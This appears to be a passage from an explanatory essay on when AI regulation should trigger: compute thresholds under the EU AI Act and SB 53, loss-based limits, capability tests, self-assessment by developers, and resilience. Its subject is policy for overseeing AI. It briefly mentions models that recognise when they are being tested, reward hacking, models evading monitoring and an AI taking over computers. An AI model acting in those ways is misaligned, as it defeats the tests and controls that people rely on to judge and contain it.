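The EU and California both use the amount of computation that goes into training a model:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal category | General-purpose model presumed to pose "systemic risk" | "Frontier model" |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue also publish a safety framework |
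| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Neither threshold stops a company from building or releasing a model. California's maximum fine of $1 million also gives some support to Katalina's worry that companies will treat fines as a business expense, since OpenAI currently brings in that much in sales about every ten minutes.

In December 2026 Anthropic showed that an efficient developer can build advanced models while staying below the Californian threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure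 includes the later stages of training as well as the first, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving stages out.

Some of Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. If so, the company would have to keep publishing a safety framework, because one such model makes it a frontier developer. But it would have to report on a new model only if that model exceeded the threshold, so a very capable model below it could be exempt.

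Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less effective every year. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and new methods then make training three times as efficient, the next developer can produce the same ability with 10²⁶ operations, which is just low enough to avoid SB 53.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that relying on 10²⁶ alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it trains its models more efficiently. A tenfold reduction would help only for a time. If training became three times as efficient every year, developers would make up the difference in about two years:

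ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose wording doesn't fit its purpose. The EU partly remedies this problem by using computing power only as a first filter. The Commission can add a smaller model to the systemic-risk category if its abilities are comparable, and a company can argue that a larger model doesn't belong there.

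International agreements would be harder to repair. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If exploiting them takes less computing power than assumed, some groups of computers that can do it will be too small for the inspectors to watch, and a secret project becomes easier.

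OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the disclosure of OpenAI's figures but explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index for their abilities:

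| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train models to maximize a score instead of doing what people want.

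### Thresholds for particular abilities

These measures matter mainly as clues to what a model can do, so several AI companies have written rules that refer to abilities directly. METR lists capability thresholds among the shared elements of twelve published safety policies. Under these policies, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance, decides how to test for it, and commits to certain precautions if a model has it. One example is OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating, which GPT-6 Astra received in 2026.

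The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one kind of test for biological weapons risk. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the examiners compare the groups' success rates. If 10% succeed alone and 25% succeed with the model, the developer must already have decided whether an increase of 15 percentage points is too much. The test also needs enough participants. With 20 people in each group, those rates would mean 5 successes with the model and 2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

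*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases much of its policy on specific abilities such as hacking and virology. (Dan Hendrycks also led the work on the definition of AGI with a score out of 100.) The paper treats AI as a matter of national security, and the threats it describes don't depend on generality. A terrorist who wants to make a virus needs an AI that knows virology, whether or not it can also run an office. Named abilities also suggest particular precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or protecting a model from theft.

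The part of their strategy on rival states has a much vaguer trigger. They expect states to threaten to sabotage one another's "destabilizing" projects, perhaps even by attacking data centres, to deter attempts to dominate the world with AI. They list defining the thresholds for escalation among the problems with no tidy technical solution. Misjudging such a threshold could start a war, so a clear trigger matters even more here than in domestic law.

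People who disagree about the future can still agree on thresholds for abilities. Open Philanthropy makes this point about "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. A company that thinks its models will never be able to help with a biological attack loses little by promising to act if they can. But Open Philanthropy warns that tests of AI aren't on track to become accurate enough for these commitments.

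A safety test often has to establish what a model *can't* do. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the examiners may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games, so the harness would have determined whether it crossed a threshold of 80%. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

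Another problem is that models are becoming too capable for the tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is no higher than a certain level. A low score on a hard test is evidence for such a limit, but a near-perfect score doesn't show how high the risk could be. The essay suggests using unsolved problems, since no model can have memorised the answers. That works fairly well in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but asking a model to invent a new pathogen would be too dangerous a test. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

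### Developers judging themselves

Even with a good test, someone has to decide whether it has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. METR's investigation found that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought after the investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish replied that many of the investigation's conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Nobody outside the company could settle the matter, because Anthropic had withheld some of the most important findings.

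McCandlish's reason for withholding them was that they were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That may be right, but it means the people with the best evidence also have the most to lose from a finding that the threshold has been crossed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that most information about the risks comes from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

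Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. This would improve on self-assessment, as long as the evaluators could publish an unwelcome conclusion and the company couldn't dismiss them for it.

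Kaplan would combine resident auditors with scores taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures than one. But somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted, and a company that could choose which one counted would again be judging itself.

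### Preparing without a trigger

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less weight on finding the right moment to act. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm before anyone knows exactly what form it will take. Measures of this kind are useful even if AGI never arrives. Software companies can use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. Email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Governments can protect whistleblowers, collect reports of accidents and hire more people who understand the technology.

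They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few trusted parties. Nonproliferation works only if nobody else can build or steal such a system. If someone does, a society that relied on this policy may have few other defences. Anthropic's figures on computing power strengthen this argument, because the fewer operations a capable model needs, the more people will eventually be able to train one.

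Resilience also suits dangers that have no obvious starting date, such as Kasirzadeh's accumulated harms, which might never set off a test of any single model. But it doesn't determine when a particular system is too dangerous to release. Better email filters wouldn't help much against an AI that could take over the computers they ran on, and a government would want the power to block the release of such a system. Preparations without a deadline are also easy to postpone, as many countries found when COVID-19 arrived.

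Whether a precaution can wait for a trigger largely depends on how long it takes. A company can delay a release within a day of a worrying test result, but repairing the software in hospitals and power stations takes years, and there may be much less warning than that. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. A hospital that waited for the announcement before replacing its old software had only those 27 days to do it.
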